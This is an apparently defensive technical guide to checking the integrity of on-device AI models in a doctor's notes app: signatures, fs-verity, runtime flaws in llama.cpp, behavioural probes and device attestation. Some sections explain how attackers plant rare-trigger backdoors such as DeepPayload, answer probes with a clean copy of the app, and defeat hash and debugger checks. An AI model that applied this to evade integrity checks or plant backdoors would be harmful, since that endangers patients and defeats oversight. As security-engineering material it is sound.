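The test result can depend on which byte the reviewer changes. If the reviewer damages the opening bytes, which describe the file's structure, the runtime may fail to read the file, so an app with no integrity check can appear to have one. Changing a weight deep inside the file leaves the structure valid, and an app without a check will load the file. The reviewer can confirm that the altered file still loads by using a test build with the check switched off.

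Some apps verify a model after downloading it, record that it passed and never check it again. The reviewer should therefore repeat the changed-byte test on a model that has already loaded successfully, and then restart the app. This requires write access to the app's private storage, so it takes a rooted phone or a special test build. To test Android's own file checks, the Android Open Source Project installs an app, alters the installed file directly on the disk and checks whether the system detects the change. That test also runs only on rooted or debuggable devices.

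The missing-signature test is worth running because Android itself had to guard against attackers removing signatures. Android apps can carry signatures in an older and a newer format, and an attacker might strip the newer, stronger one in the hope that the phone will accept the older one. The older signature therefore records that a newer one should be present, and Android 7.0 and later reject the app if the newer one is missing, according to the Android Open Source Project.

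### What the app's own signature covers

Both platforms require developers to sign their apps, including any bundled model, but neither checks the model every time the app loads it.

Android's newer signature formats cover the whole app package. During installation, Android hashes the package and compares the result with the signature, so changing one byte of a bundled model makes the installation fail. The signature doesn't prove who the developer is, because Android accepts certificates that developers make themselves. Someone could replace the model, sign the altered app with a new key and offer it on a website. Android would install the altered app on a phone that doesn't have the original, but would reject it as an update to the original.

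After installation, the protection depends on the phone. Recent Android versions try to switch on a block-by-block check called fs-verity for every installed package. If that fails, the install code, which the e Foundation mirrors, logs the failure and carries on. Google engineer Victor Hsieh warns in *Enable fs-verity to all APKs on install* that this mode "does not imply security", because without a signature an attacker can switch on the same protection for any file. Android can also enforce a package's signature again when the phone starts. Hsieh's *Ensure signature for allowlisted system app update on boot* describes the first form of this enforcement, which applied only to a list of updated system apps and so wouldn't cover the notes app.

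On iPhones, an app's signature covers a bundled model through hashes. Apple's *TN3126* explains that each app contains a file listing the SHA-256 hash of every resource, and that the signed part of the app includes that file's hash. If someone changes the model, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they also update the list, the signature is no longer valid. A reviewer can look up a bundled model's expected hash in the list.

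The checks iPhones make while an app runs apply to code. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* describes signature checks on all executable memory pages as the phone loads them, and Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* adds a check on the app's libraries at launch. Model weights are data, so neither check applies to them, and an iPhone may load altered weights even when both checks work reliably.

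The app's signature does not cover a model that the app downloads from the developer's server. It still helps indirectly, because it protects the public key and the checking code inside the app. A bundled model can also lose its protection, because some apps copy it from the package into their own storage, for example when the runtime expects a separate file. The app can overwrite that copy, so a reviewer should test it as if it were a download.

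### Between the check and the use

A load-time check shows that the file was correct when the app hashed it. But runtimes often map a large model into memory instead of copying it all at once, and the system then fetches each part from storage when it is first needed. If someone changes part of the file after the check but before the system fetches that part, the app runs weights that it never verified.

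If the model is in the notes app's private storage, only malware with system privileges, the owner of a rooted phone or a library inside the app itself could do this. On iPhones, Core AI also makes a specialised copy of the model for each phone, and verifying the shipped file doesn't verify that copy. Huang and colleagues argue that protection has to extend to every form in which the phone stores or transforms a model. Compiled models can be changed too. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite DeepPayload, an attack that modified models after their developers had compiled and distributed them.

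Checking more often narrows the gap but takes time. At an assumed 1 GB per second, a phone would take about 2.6 seconds to hash the 2.58 GB of Gemma 4 E2B, longer than the 1.8 seconds Google reports for the model's first token on a phone's main processor. Developers will therefore be tempted to verify the model once and reuse the result.

fs-verity is designed to avoid this choice. It is part of Linux, on which Android runs, and it checks each block of a file as the system reads it from storage. Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* explains how. The system divides the file into blocks, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes these in turn, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash, which depends on every byte of the file. This structure is known as a Merkle tree.

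A 2 GiB model file contains 2,147,483,648 ÷ 4,096 = 524,288 data blocks of 4,096 bytes each. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so one block has room for 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 hashes. The hashes of the data blocks fill 524,288 ÷ 128 = 4,096 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 32 more, and the hashes of those 32 fit into a single block. The tree therefore has three levels and 4,129 hash blocks, which take up about 16 MiB, less than 1% of the model's size. Three levels are enough for any file up to 8 GiB, so they would also be enough for Gemma 4 E2B.

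When the model needs a data block, the system hashes that block and compares the result with the hash stored on the lowest level. It then checks the block that holds the stored hash against the level above, and so on up to the root. This requires hashing four blocks, or 16 KiB, while an ordinary check would hash all 2 GiB. If a byte has changed, the hashes don't match and the read fails. The app gets an error or crashes when it first reads the damaged block, which may be minutes into a session. Although this is an ungraceful failure, a reviewer can count it as a pass as long as no summary came from the altered block.

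fs-verity makes a file read-only, but somebody with access to the folder can still delete it and put another in its place, with its own valid tree. The app therefore has to open the file, ask the system for the file's fs-verity digest and check the publisher's signature on that digest. Getting the digest takes the same short time whatever the size of the file, and from then on the system enforces it on every read of that file. The digest is not the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash. It combines the root hash with details such as the file size, because the root hash alone can't always distinguish a large file from a small one. A reviewer who compares the digest with a published SHA-256 hash will see a mismatch even when the file is perfectly good.

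In comments on the source code, the Android Open Source Project (2019) recommends that developers put their public key in the app, store a signature next to the downloaded file and verify the file's digest before using it. But ordinary apps can't follow this advice. Hsieh explains in *Move 2 new FileIntegrityManager APIs to @SystemApi* that Google withdrew the two necessary functions from the public interface because they might affect storage speed across the whole phone. The withdrawal was to last until engineers had fixed the performance problem. According to Android Developers' *FileIntegrityManager*, apps can still only check whether the phone supports fs-verity, not switch it on.

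The notes app has three imperfect options. It can read the model into memory, hash that copy and run the same copy. Changing the stored file after the check then has no effect, but the copy may use 2 GB or more of memory that the system can't easily free. It can bundle the model in the package and get fs-verity on phones where the setup succeeded. Or it can hash the file at every load and accept a short gap between the check and the load, which only an attacker with access to the app's private storage could exploit. The last option is probably reasonable for most apps, because an attacker with system privileges could also alter the model in memory.

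### A test on Apple's own models

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) tested whether a phone detects an altered model file. They studied the models that Apple builds into its operating systems for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. They gathered 1,137 artifacts (models, compiled bundles and loose files of weights) from six system images and two devices. Of these, 368 contained readable weights without any encryption that the researchers' software recognised. Like the 41% from 2020, this figure concerns secrecy.

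The researchers ran the tampering experiment on a jailbroken virtual iphone with iOS 26.1. One model on the phone helps decide whether to suggest grouping events together or showing the most recent ones. The researchers changed 16 of the 208 bytes in its weight file, which hold four weights, and gave the model eight test inputs. Its answer switched from grouping to most recent, with a probability of 1.0, on seven of them and ended in a tie on the eighth. In a second model, which predicts whether someone will engage with a widget, a 64-byte change switched the prediction for every test input from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged".

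Both altered models loaded and ran. In the code they inspected, the researchers found no checksum, signature or other check on the weights at the time of use. The only barrier was the sealed system volume, the read-only part of storage that holds the operating system. The phone verifies the volume's seal as it starts. On the jailbroken device, the researchers could make the volume writable until the next restart, which restored the seal and the original predictions.

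The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could corrupt a normally protected iPhone by changing 16 bytes, because even malware with system privileges can't write to that phone's sealed volume. The researchers made the edits on a virtual device and didn't repeat them on a physical iPhone, though they argue that the missing check is a property of the platform. They also inspected only some of the code, so a check could exist elsewhere. They measured the models' predictions through Apple's programming interface and didn't observe an iPhone feature acting on a false prediction. The 16 bytes were almost 8% of a 208-byte file, but a language model has billions of weights, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them an attacker would have to change to make it leave out allergies.

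The researchers conclude that hashing each file at load time would have caught every one of their edits with little computation. That is surely correct for these edits, since hashing 208 bytes takes almost no time. A hash is less certain to stop the attacker they had in mind. Someone who can rewrite the system volume may also be able to disable the comparison, as the owner of a rooted phone can. Detecting that requires outside help, such as a server that receives the hash in an attested report.

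Apple has not ruled on this finding because the researchers didn't submit it, reasoning that exploiting it already requires system privileges. They did submit a crash that shows a limit of integrity checks. Apple's own hand-gesture model, unmodified, crashed the program that loaded it in all four attempts on an ordinary iPad Pro. Apple reproduced the crash and replied that it affects only the app that loads the model and crosses no security boundary, and the researchers agree. The model's hash would have matched every time, so a hash check can pass an authentic file that contains something the runtime can't handle.

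The collection also shows how outsiders could check system models, whose files an ordinary app never handles. All 22 iPad models in one of the formats were bit-for-bit identical to their iPhone counterparts. Since Apple publishes its system images, a laboratory could compile reference hashes from them and check the files on a test device against those hashes. It should hash each file separately, because three Apple TV models had the same weight files as the iPhone versions and differed only in an internal build label, so a single hash over each bundle would have raised three false alarms.

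### Models that learn on the phone

All these checks assume that the correct bytes stay the same, but training changes the weights of a model that learns from its user. If the notes app learns a doctor's abbreviations overnight, for example, its weights no longer match the manifest in the morning, and a strict check rejects a model that is working as intended. If the developer then switches the check off, the app has no way to distinguish legitimate training from an intruder's edit.

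Apple's Core ML framework allows such training. Agyemang and colleagues found the setting that permits it in 11 of their artifacts, which were copies of three models, two of which they had altered in the tampering experiment. They point out that personalisation looks exactly like tampering at the file level. For these three models the problem is so far only a possibility, because the update process never wrote to the copies that Apple shipped, and damaging the files that describe the trainable layers had no effect on predictions.

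A developer can avoid most of the difficulty by never changing the approved weights. The app keeps the publisher's model read-only and stores what it has learned in a small separate file that adjusts the model's behaviour. The signed manifest still covers the publisher's model, all four claims about that model can be tested as before, and only the small file needs different treatment.

After each training session, the app can sign the small file with a key held in the phone's secure hardware. The signature should also cover the version of the model that the file belongs to and a counter that rises with every update. The app then rejects a file that was changed outside a training session or paired with the wrong model. It can also reject an older file, provided it stores the latest count where an attacker can't reset it. This signature is weaker evidence than the publisher's because it shows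 only that the phone's key signed the file, and malware that has taken over the app might be able to use that key too. The publisher approved the training procedure but has never seen the result. The key also can't leave the phone, so a doctor who buys a new phone will have to train the app again.

Some models don't allow this separation, because training changes the main weights directly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning usually alters only some of the parameters, and calls for measuring and re-signing those without verifying the whole model again. A hash tree suits this because, if training changes one block of the 2 GiB file, the app has to recompute four hashes to get the new root. fs-verity makes the file read-only, so the developer would have to build and maintain the tree in the app.

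The negative tests change accordingly. A reviewer alters one byte of the learned file while no training is running, and the app must discard the file and return to the approved model. The reviewer then installs a new version of the main model, and the app must not combine it with adjustments learned for the old one. Interrupting a training session halfway should leave the previous state in place. Deleting everything the app has learned should restore the publisher's model exactly, which the reviewer can confirm with an ordinary hash.

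None of these tests detects bad training data. If the doctor keeps pasting in letters that misuse an abbreviation, the app will learn the error and sign the file that contains it. The file will be intact, current and matched to the right model, and only a test of the summaries can reveal the mistake.

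## Integrity of the running model

Matching hashes show that the notes app loaded the approved model file, but not that the doctor gets the summary this model would have written from the full note. Suppose someone alters the app so that it passes only the first 300 words of each note to the model. If the doctor lists allergies at the end of a longer note, the summary will leave them out, even though every check against the manifest succeeds. A change to the weights in memory could also alter the summary without making these checks fail, as could a library that edits the summary before the app saves it.

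### Changes before the model runs

An attacker can make a model fail without modifying the app. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) took models from ten Android apps and gave them inputs with alterations too slight for a person to notice. All ten models made mistakes, and they misclassified 23% of the altered inputs. The attacks succeeded more than three times as often when the researchers knew which public model the developer had adapted. A hash or signature can't reveal such an attack, because only the input has changed. About a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed describe attacks of this kind, but none of the defence papers addresses them.

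In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the code between the user's photo and the model, without altering either one. They collected 1,046 apps from image-related categories on Google Play and found 517 that used TensorFlow Lite, Google's runtime for small models. Of those, 320 used ML Kit. Before ML Kit analyses a picture, it records the picture's height, width and rotation in much the same way in every app. The researchers could therefore automate the search for this code, replace the values with wrong ones and rebuild the app. Many developers scramble the names in their code to make it harder to read, but this didn't prevent the attack because it leaves fixed values unchanged.

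The researchers managed to insert their code into 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%), and they counted each of these as a successful attack whether or not the app then gave wrong results. The paper shows the results for two apps, in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working once the rotation was wrong. The researchers say most of the altered apps they picked at random no longer worked normally, but they don't say how many they picked. They measured the effect on speed with Google's sample code, where larger pictures took longer to process.

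The attack also works only if a victim installs the altered app, which Sang and colleagues assume spreads through third-party stores that seldom check what they distribute. Huang and colleagues list the attack among those by someone who controls only the inputs, but this attacker has to change the app's code and re-sign the app with a new key. Comparing the app's signing certificate with the developer's would expose the change.

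Users would soon notice a face detector that finds no faces, but they are less likely to notice that a note has lost its last paragraph. Sang and colleagues expect similar changes to work on text and on the model's output, but they tested neither.

### Flaws in the runtime library

The runtime can also be vulnerable when nobody has altered the app. At the security conference DEF CON in August 2026, two researchers from the company Cyera presented ten flaws in llama.cpp, an open-source library that runs language models on servers, computers and phones. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) explains that the library's C and C++ code reserves and releases memory by hand, without the automatic safeguards of newer languages. A mistake can let an attacker take over the program.

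One of their demonstrations concerns a wrapper, a layer of code that connects an Android app to the llama.cpp library. The llama.cpp project used to offer this wrapper as a sample, and dozens of projects copied it. An app with this wrapper could release a running model's memory while another part of the app was still using it, for instance when the user left the screen in the middle of an answer. Tokarev and Itach showed that an attacker who can influence what the app next puts in that memory can run code with the app's permissions. In the notes app, such code could read patients' notes or rewrite summaries, and the model file would still match its hash.

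VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Race Condition Use-After-Free via llama-android.cpp* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 7.3 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high, meaning the attack is difficult to carry out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added on 7 August that it knew of no exploitation.

Many of the ten flaws don't reach phones at all. The table groups them by the part of llama.cpp that contains them.

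| Part of llama.cpp | Flaws | What an attacker needs | Relevance to phone apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Android wrapper, builds b1886 to b7445 | 4 | A malicious or damaged model file, or influence over the app's calls and their timing | Affects Android apps that copied the wrapper |
| Core function that reserves memory for a batch of tokens | 1 | Control over the sizes that the app passes to it | Affects Android and iPhone apps that don't check those sizes |
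| Restoring saved model state | 2 | Write access to the folder with the saved state | Matters only if the app saves and restores state, which the Android sample doesn't |
| Request handling in llama-server, a separate program | 3 | The ability to send requests to the server | Matters only if the app runs the server |

A bad model file can trigger two of the three wrapper flaws. *CVE-2026-70638 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a crafted file that could let an attacker run code. *CVE-2026-70639* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers a corrupt or truncated file that crashes the app. The third flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-43622*, is a mismatch between how the wrapper reserves memory and how it releases it.

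Some of the other flaws could change a model's answers directly. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), restoring a malicious saved state can corrupt the model's weights in memory. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) describes a request to the server that distorts the probabilities used to pick each token, which can change the output without altering the weights.

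llama.cpp replaced the old wrapper in build b7446, in December 2025. Tokarev and Itach consider the Android flaw they demonstrated only partly fixed, because the new wrapper prevents clashes between calls from the app's Kotlin code but not between calls from other native code in the same app. Five of the ten flaws were still open when they checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026, and they have published their own patches for those.

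The public records can mislead a developer who looks up these flaws. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1283–b9058 Integer Overflow in llama_batch_init() Function* (2026) covers the core function, and its title suggests that builds after b9058 are safe, but Tokarev and Itach found the flaw in b9445. They announced the ten flaws under record numbers from 43622 to 43632, but three of the four Android records are numbered from 70638 to 70640. A search limited to the announced range could miss most of the flaws that matter to phones.

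Other flaws make the model file itself dangerous to open. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a crafted file that makes llama.cpp reserve far too little memory, a flaw fixed in build b7824. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a similar error that remained after an earlier fix until build b8146. An app should therefore verify a model's signature before the runtime reads any part of the file. The problem extends beyond llama.cpp. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, a conference talk that also covers TensorFlow Lite, warns that a file can load successfully even when its settings are each valid but unsafe in combination.

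The number of exposed phones is unclear. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* claims that most offline AI apps copied the flawed reference code, but gives no count. Tokarev and Itach name five Android apps that use llama.cpp, but do not say which contain the old wrapper.

A publisher can answer the question for its own app if it keeps an inventory of the runtime, separate from the manifest of model files. The inventory should record the llama.cpp build, the hash of the compiled library, the origin of the wrapper and the optional features in use. Automatic tools may miss some of this because they usually list only the packages that an app declares, not an old wrapper that a developer pasted into the project. A tester can look for that wrapper's function names in the compiled app.

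Developers may ship llama.cpp without knowing it. In *Run an LLM and Whisper on the Phone, With No Server Bill*, Almog (2026) announces that Codename One, a toolkit for building mobile apps, now runs language models on Android and iOS through llama.cpp. Developers who use this feature write code for Codename One and depend on the toolkit for the llama.cpp build.

Somebody also has to compare each new vulnerability record with the inventory and, if the app is affected, release an update, because a library inside an app doesn't update itself. In late November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reported a critical flaw in a llama.cpp server component that phone apps rarely need. The fix is in build b12658, more than 3,000 build numbers after the one Tokarev and Itach checked in June.

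### Detecting interference while the app runs

Some attackers have enough control over the phone to change a running app without exploiting a flaw. A debugger lets them pause the app and read or edit its memory. An instrumentation tool such as Frida, which security testers use routinely, inserts code into the running app and can intercept any function. An attacker could use it to replace the finished summary just before the app displays it.

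An app can detect a debugger by reading the operating system's record of whether one is attached. It can also look for the traces that instrumentation tools tend to leave, such as an unfamiliar library in the app's memory or a background task with a telltale name. To detect code changes, the app can hash its code in memory and compare the result with a value from the build. It can also inspect the first instructions of important functions, since a jump to an unexpected place is a common sign of interception.

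The app can check the weights in the same way, although they are harder to compare. Runtimes often rearrange weights for faster computation or copy them to the graphics processor, so the bytes in memory no longer match the file. The publisher would need a reference hash for each arrangement. The app would also have to hash the copy that the runtime uses, because that copy could be altered while another in memory remains intact.

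An attacker with system privileges can defeat both these checks and the load-time check, for instance by making the operating system report that no debugger is attached or by showing the app an unaltered copy of its code. A second check can detect tampering with the first, but the second is itself unprotected. An app can't solve this problem on its own, because all its information about the phone comes through an operating system that the attacker controls.

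Defenders reply that a check can be useful even if it can be beaten. Sang and colleagues could attack 261 apps with one method because ML Kit looks much the same in all of them. If each app checked its preprocessing code in a different place and in a different way, an attacker would have to study each app separately, and again after each update. The study offers some support for this, since certain apps wouldn't install after the alteration, and the researchers, short of time, attacked only apps with simple encryption or none. These obstacles slowed down researchers who had hundreds of apps to get through, but they would do less against someone determined to alter this notes app.

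Defenders can also have the app send its results to a server that the attacker doesn't control. The server can request the hash of a randomly chosen part of the code or model, combined with a fresh random number so that an old answer can't be reused. It can also compare results across phones. If 200 phones suddenly report the same unknown signing certificate, a repackaged app is probably spreading.

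An attacker can still compute the right answers from an untouched copy of the app while running the altered one, so servers also request attestation from the phone's hardware or platform. Running the model in a hardware-isolated environment would protect it from much of this malware.

False alarms limit how strictly an app can respond. Some security products and accessibility tools behave like instrumentation, and some owners root their phones for harmless reasons. Switching off summaries mid-consultation because of one ambiguous signal would annoy the doctor and might harm the patient. A warning and a report to the publisher are probably enough for a single weak signal, while a failed code hash justifies stopping.

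### Checking answers to known inputs

In a behavioural check, the publisher runs the approved model on a set of inputs, called probes, and records the outputs. The app on the phone later runs the same probes, and a mismatch shows that something between input and output has changed. This check can detect altered weights, a faulty runtime or a wrong tokenizer, even if nobody knows in advance where the fault is. For a model that comes with the operating system, it may be the only way a publisher can check more than the version number.

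The chance of detection depends on how many inputs the change affects. Let f be the share of inputs on which the altered system gives a different output, and let n be the number of probes, each drawn independently from the same kind of input. One probe misses the change with probability 1 − f, and all n miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one probe detects it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

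| Share of inputs affected (f) | Probes (n) | Calculation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 3 | 1 − (1/8)³ = 1 − 1/512 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.368 | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.999 | 0.1% |

The 7/8 figure comes from the 16-byte edit to Apple's model, which switched the answer on seven of eight test inputs. Eight inputs give only a rough estimate, but a change that broad is easy to detect. For rare changes, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f probes, where f is the fraction of inputs affected. If one input in a million is affected, a phone would need three million probes, which would take more than two months at two seconds each.

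Probes work much better when the publisher designs them for a particular danger. Suppose an altered model drops penicillin allergies but otherwise behaves normally, and 1% of notes mention such an allergy. A hundred random notes would have a 63% chance of revealing the change, while a single note that mentions the allergy would reveal it almost every time. For the notes app, a set of invented notes covering common allergies, dangerous drug combinations and dosage units is likely to be more useful than thousands of random ones.

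The formula also assumes that the probes are independent. Running the same probe ten times adds almost nothing, and running ten versions of one note with different patient names adds little more. An attacker who finds the probes inside the app can make the altered model answer them correctly. The publisher can make this harder by sending new probes from a server, although an attacker who has kept the approved model can use it to answer them.

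A probe should also enter the app at the same point as ordinary input. In Sang and colleagues' attack, a photo that goes through ML Kit's normal preprocessing would reveal the wrong rotation, but one that the tester had already resized and rotated would go straight to the model and reveal nothing. The notes app should likewise treat a probe as an ordinary note and compare both the model's raw output and the text the app would save. It must then delete the result so that an invented patient doesn't end up in the records.

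The same arithmetic applies to spot checks of weights in memory. Hashing a random 1% of Gemma 4 E2B's blocks would take about 0.03 seconds instead of 2.6. If malware alters one block every time the app runs, each spot check has a 1% chance of including that block, so 100 runs with one check each give a 63% chance of detection. A spot check is fast enough to run for every summary, provided the app has a reference hash for each block.

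### Backdoors with a rare trigger

Random probes are weakest against a backdoor, a hidden change that takes effect only when the input contains a particular trigger. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises traffic signs. An attacker modifies the model so that it misreads signs bearing a specially designed mark but still reads signs without the mark correctly.

DeepPayload (2021), the attack on compiled models, creates such a backdoor without retraining the original network. It adds a small second network that detects the trigger in an input, and a branch that returns the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and the model's usual answer otherwise.

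Ordinary probes are unlikely to detect an added network that responds only to a trigger. The original weights still produce the original scores, so even an exact comparison finds no difference unless the added network misclassifies an ordinary input as the trigger. In the notes app, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in a referral letter. If the phrase appeared by chance in one note in a million, f would be 0.000001, and 1,000 probes would have the 0.1% chance of detection shown in the table. An attacker can also choose a phrase that nobody would write by chance. An accuracy test on thousands of real notes would miss the added network for the same reason.

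Checking the model file's hash would expose DeepPayload, because the attack adds operations to a file that the publisher has already approved. A hash check detects any change to the file, however rare its effect, but nothing that happens after the file has loaded. Probes can detect faults at any step from note to summary if those faults affect enough inputs.

If a supplier planted the backdoor before the publisher signed the model, probes are unlikely to help any more than the hash does, because the publisher recorded its reference outputs from the corrupted model. Inspecting the computation graph might reveal a separate trigger detector like the one DeepPayload adds, since the model's published design wouldn't include one, but a backdoor trained into the ordinary weights adds no extra parts to find. Huang and colleagues also list a backdoor attack that works through quantisation, which rounds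 a model's weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone. Such a backdoor might appear only after the conversion, so a publisher should inspect and probe the converted model as well as the original.

### Differences between processors

A behavioural check has to allow for the same model giving slightly different results on different phones. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A phone's main processor, graphics processor and AI chip add up long sums in different orders, and some use fewer bits.

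At each step, a language model scores every possible next token. When two tokens score almost the same, rounding can decide which ranks first, and the rest of the summary may then change. Comparing finished summaries word for word would therefore wrongly flag many phones that haven't been tampered with. A better check gives the model a fixed note and a fixed summary, then compares its scores at each position with reference scores. Because the summary is fixed, one changed token can't affect the rest, and the random word choice that many apps use doesn't matter. This check skips the code that turns scores into text, so the app still needs a few probes of the final summary. These can test for essential facts, such as an allergy.

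The publisher can set the tolerance by experiment. It runs the approved model on every supported combination of phone, processor and runtime version, and records how far the scores differ from a reference. It then does the same with models that the check should reject, such as the previous release, a more heavily compressed copy and a version with a few altered weights. The tolerance should fall between the largest difference for the approved model and the smallest difference for the others. For example, if the approved model differs by up to 0.002 and the others by at least 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 leaves a margin on both sides. If the ranges overlap, using a separate reference for each type of processor may separate them. If it doesn't, the check can't detect the alterations that fall in the overlap.

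Rare false alarms add up over many probes. Suppose a genuine phone exceeds the limit on one probe in 10,000. With 1,000 independent probes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Among 100,000 genuine phones, the check would wrongly flag about 9,500 for tampering.

Requiring two mismatches before raising the alarm reduces false alarms to about 0.5% but makes real changes harder to detect, especially subtle ones. For a change that affects one input in 1,000, the chance of detection with 1,000 probes falls from 63% to 26%. For the broad change with f = 7/8 and three probes, it falls only from 99.8% to 95.7%.

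These figures understate the risk of false alarms, because errors on a genuine phone are rarely independent. A new graphics driver can push dozens of probes over the limit at once, on every phone that receives it. The app can rerun the failed probes on the main processor. If the mismatch disappears, a driver is the likely cause. A tampered graphics library would produce the same pattern, however, so the app should keep using the main processor until the publisher has investigated. If the mismatch remains, the app should treat it like a failed hash and stop summarising.

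## Attestation of the app and the device

An altered copy of the notes app could report a correct model hash to the publisher's server without hashing anything. Attestation makes such a report harder to fake. The main forms on phones are Android key attestation, Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest. None of them covers a model that the app downloads, so a publisher that wants evidence about the model has to build its own check.

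### Android key attestation

Before Android 7.0 was released in 2016, Android phones could store keys in secure hardware, but a server couldn't confirm that a particular key was there. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* explains that the system accepted what the key-storage software reported about itself. Since Android 7.0, the secure hardware can issue a certificate for a key. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian company that develops attestation software, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describe how a server checks this certificate.

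1. *Challenge.* The server sends the app a random number that it will accept only once. The app asks the secure hardware for a new key pair, and the hardware writes the number into the key's certificate. A certificate recorded last week contains last week's number, so the server can reject it.
2. *Certificate chain.* A key inside the phone signs the new certificate, and further certificates link that key to a root key that belongs to Google. The server verifies each signature and compares the root with the copies it holds. An attacker can attach extra certificates to the end of a genuine chain, so the server should read only the attestation data nearest the root.
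3. *Security level.* The certificate shows whether the attestation came from ordinary software, from a hardware-isolated environment or from a separate security chip. The server should reject the software level. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 sign such certificates with a key that appears in Android's public source code, so anyone could have made them.
4. *Boot state.* The certificate records whether the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked, and whether verified boot accepted the system. It also gives the system's security patch level.
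5. *App identity.* The certificate contains the app's package name and version and a hash of the developer's signing certificate. Android supplies these details and the secure hardware only copies them, so the server shouldn't rely on them if the boot state is wrong. A publisher that has changed its signing key must accept the hashes of all its legitimate certificates.
6. *Revocation.* Google publishes a list of attestation keys that it no longer trusts, for instance because an attacker extracted one. The server looks up every certificate in the chain.

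Google warns developers not to validate the chain on the phone that produced it, because a compromised system could make a false certificate pass.

The list of trusted roots also needs maintenance. Google introduced an additional root key in February 2026 and planned for all phones that fetch their attestation certificates over the network to use it by 10 April. A server that still trusts only the old root will reject genuine phones that use the new one. Google advises against downloading the list automatically while the server runs, because an attacker who tampered with the download could add their own root.

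### Play Integrity and App Attest

With key attestation, the publisher's server evaluates the evidence itself, while Play Integrity leaves that to Google. The notes app requests an encrypted token from Google Play and forwards it to the server, which usually has Google decrypt it. The result shows whether the installed app matches a version that Google Play distributed, and whether the user obtained it there. It also gives the phone up to three labels, for basic, device and strong integrity. Since May 2025, the device label on Android 13 and later has required hardware-backed evidence, and the strong label has also required a security update from the past year. Publishers can request further information, such as whether another running app could capture the screen.

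With App Attest, the notes app first creates a key in the Secure Enclave, and Apple's servers certify that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The app can then sign requests with the key without contacting Apple. Each signed request, which Apple calls an assertion, includes a counter that must increase, so the app's server can recognise a reused assertion. The key survives app updates but not reinstallation or a move to a new phone.

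App Attest doesn't report a boot state. Apple warns developers that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, and tells them to treat its result as one part of a risk assessment.

| | Android key attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the app | Package name, version and signing certificate, as Android reports them | A match with a version that Google Play distributed | The developer's team and the app's identifier |
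| Evidence about the phone | Security level, bootloader lock, boot state, patch level | Google's integrity labels | A genuine Apple device |
| Where the server's fresh value goes | The new key's certificate | The token request | The data that the app's key signs |
| Evidence about a downloaded model | None | None | None |

Google states that a valid chain in key attestation establishes that the key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and that it has the properties listed in the certificate. Those properties concern the key, the system and the app. Neither Play Integrity's verdict nor App Attest's certificate has a field for files that the app fetched after installation. If Google Play recognises the installed package, that recognition covers a model bundled in the package, but not a copy that the app has since moved into its own storage.

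### Adding the model's hash

All three systems let the app include an arbitrary value in the signed statement. A publisher can use this value for the model's hash.

Let *c* be a fresh 32-byte challenge from the server, *m* the SHA-256 hash that the app computes over its model files, and *v* the model's version number. The app calculates

*d* = SHA-256(*c* ‖ *m* ‖ *v*)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. It then signs *d* with its attested key. The full exchange has four steps.

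1. After installation, the server attests the app and stores the public half of its key.
2. When the app has downloaded a model, it requests a challenge, hashes the files and returns *m*, *v* and the signature on *d*.
3. The server recalculates *d* from the challenge it issued and the values it received. It verifies the signature and marks the challenge as used. Then it looks for *m* on the list of approved models for that type of phone and confirms that *v* is still permitted.
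4. If everything matches, the server returns a permit, a short signed statement that names the app's key, the model version and an expiry date.

On an iPhone, the app would sign *d* in an App Attest assertion. On Android, it could also put *d* into a Play Integrity request, which gives the server a fresh verdict on the app and the phone along with the hash. The server doesn't need the doctor's notes for any of these checks.

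The app must compute *m* from the files themselves. A developer could easily write code that copies the expected hash from the manifest and signs it. The server would then approve every phone, whatever model was on it.

Publishers also have to decide what the app can do only with the server's approval. A yes-or-no answer is weak protection, because an attacker who has altered the app can make it ignore a "no". In many designs, the server's approval releases the key that decrypts the model. This protects the model from theft but doesn't stop an attacker from substituting another one. In the notes app, it would be better to require approval for adding summaries to the patient's file. The app signs each summary with its attested key, and the hospital's record system accepts only summaries that have both a valid signature and a current permit.

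### From a valid signature to the model that ran

When the server receives a valid signature, the publisher can conclude that the approved model wrote the summary the doctor is reading only if seven statements are true. Each can be false independently of the others.

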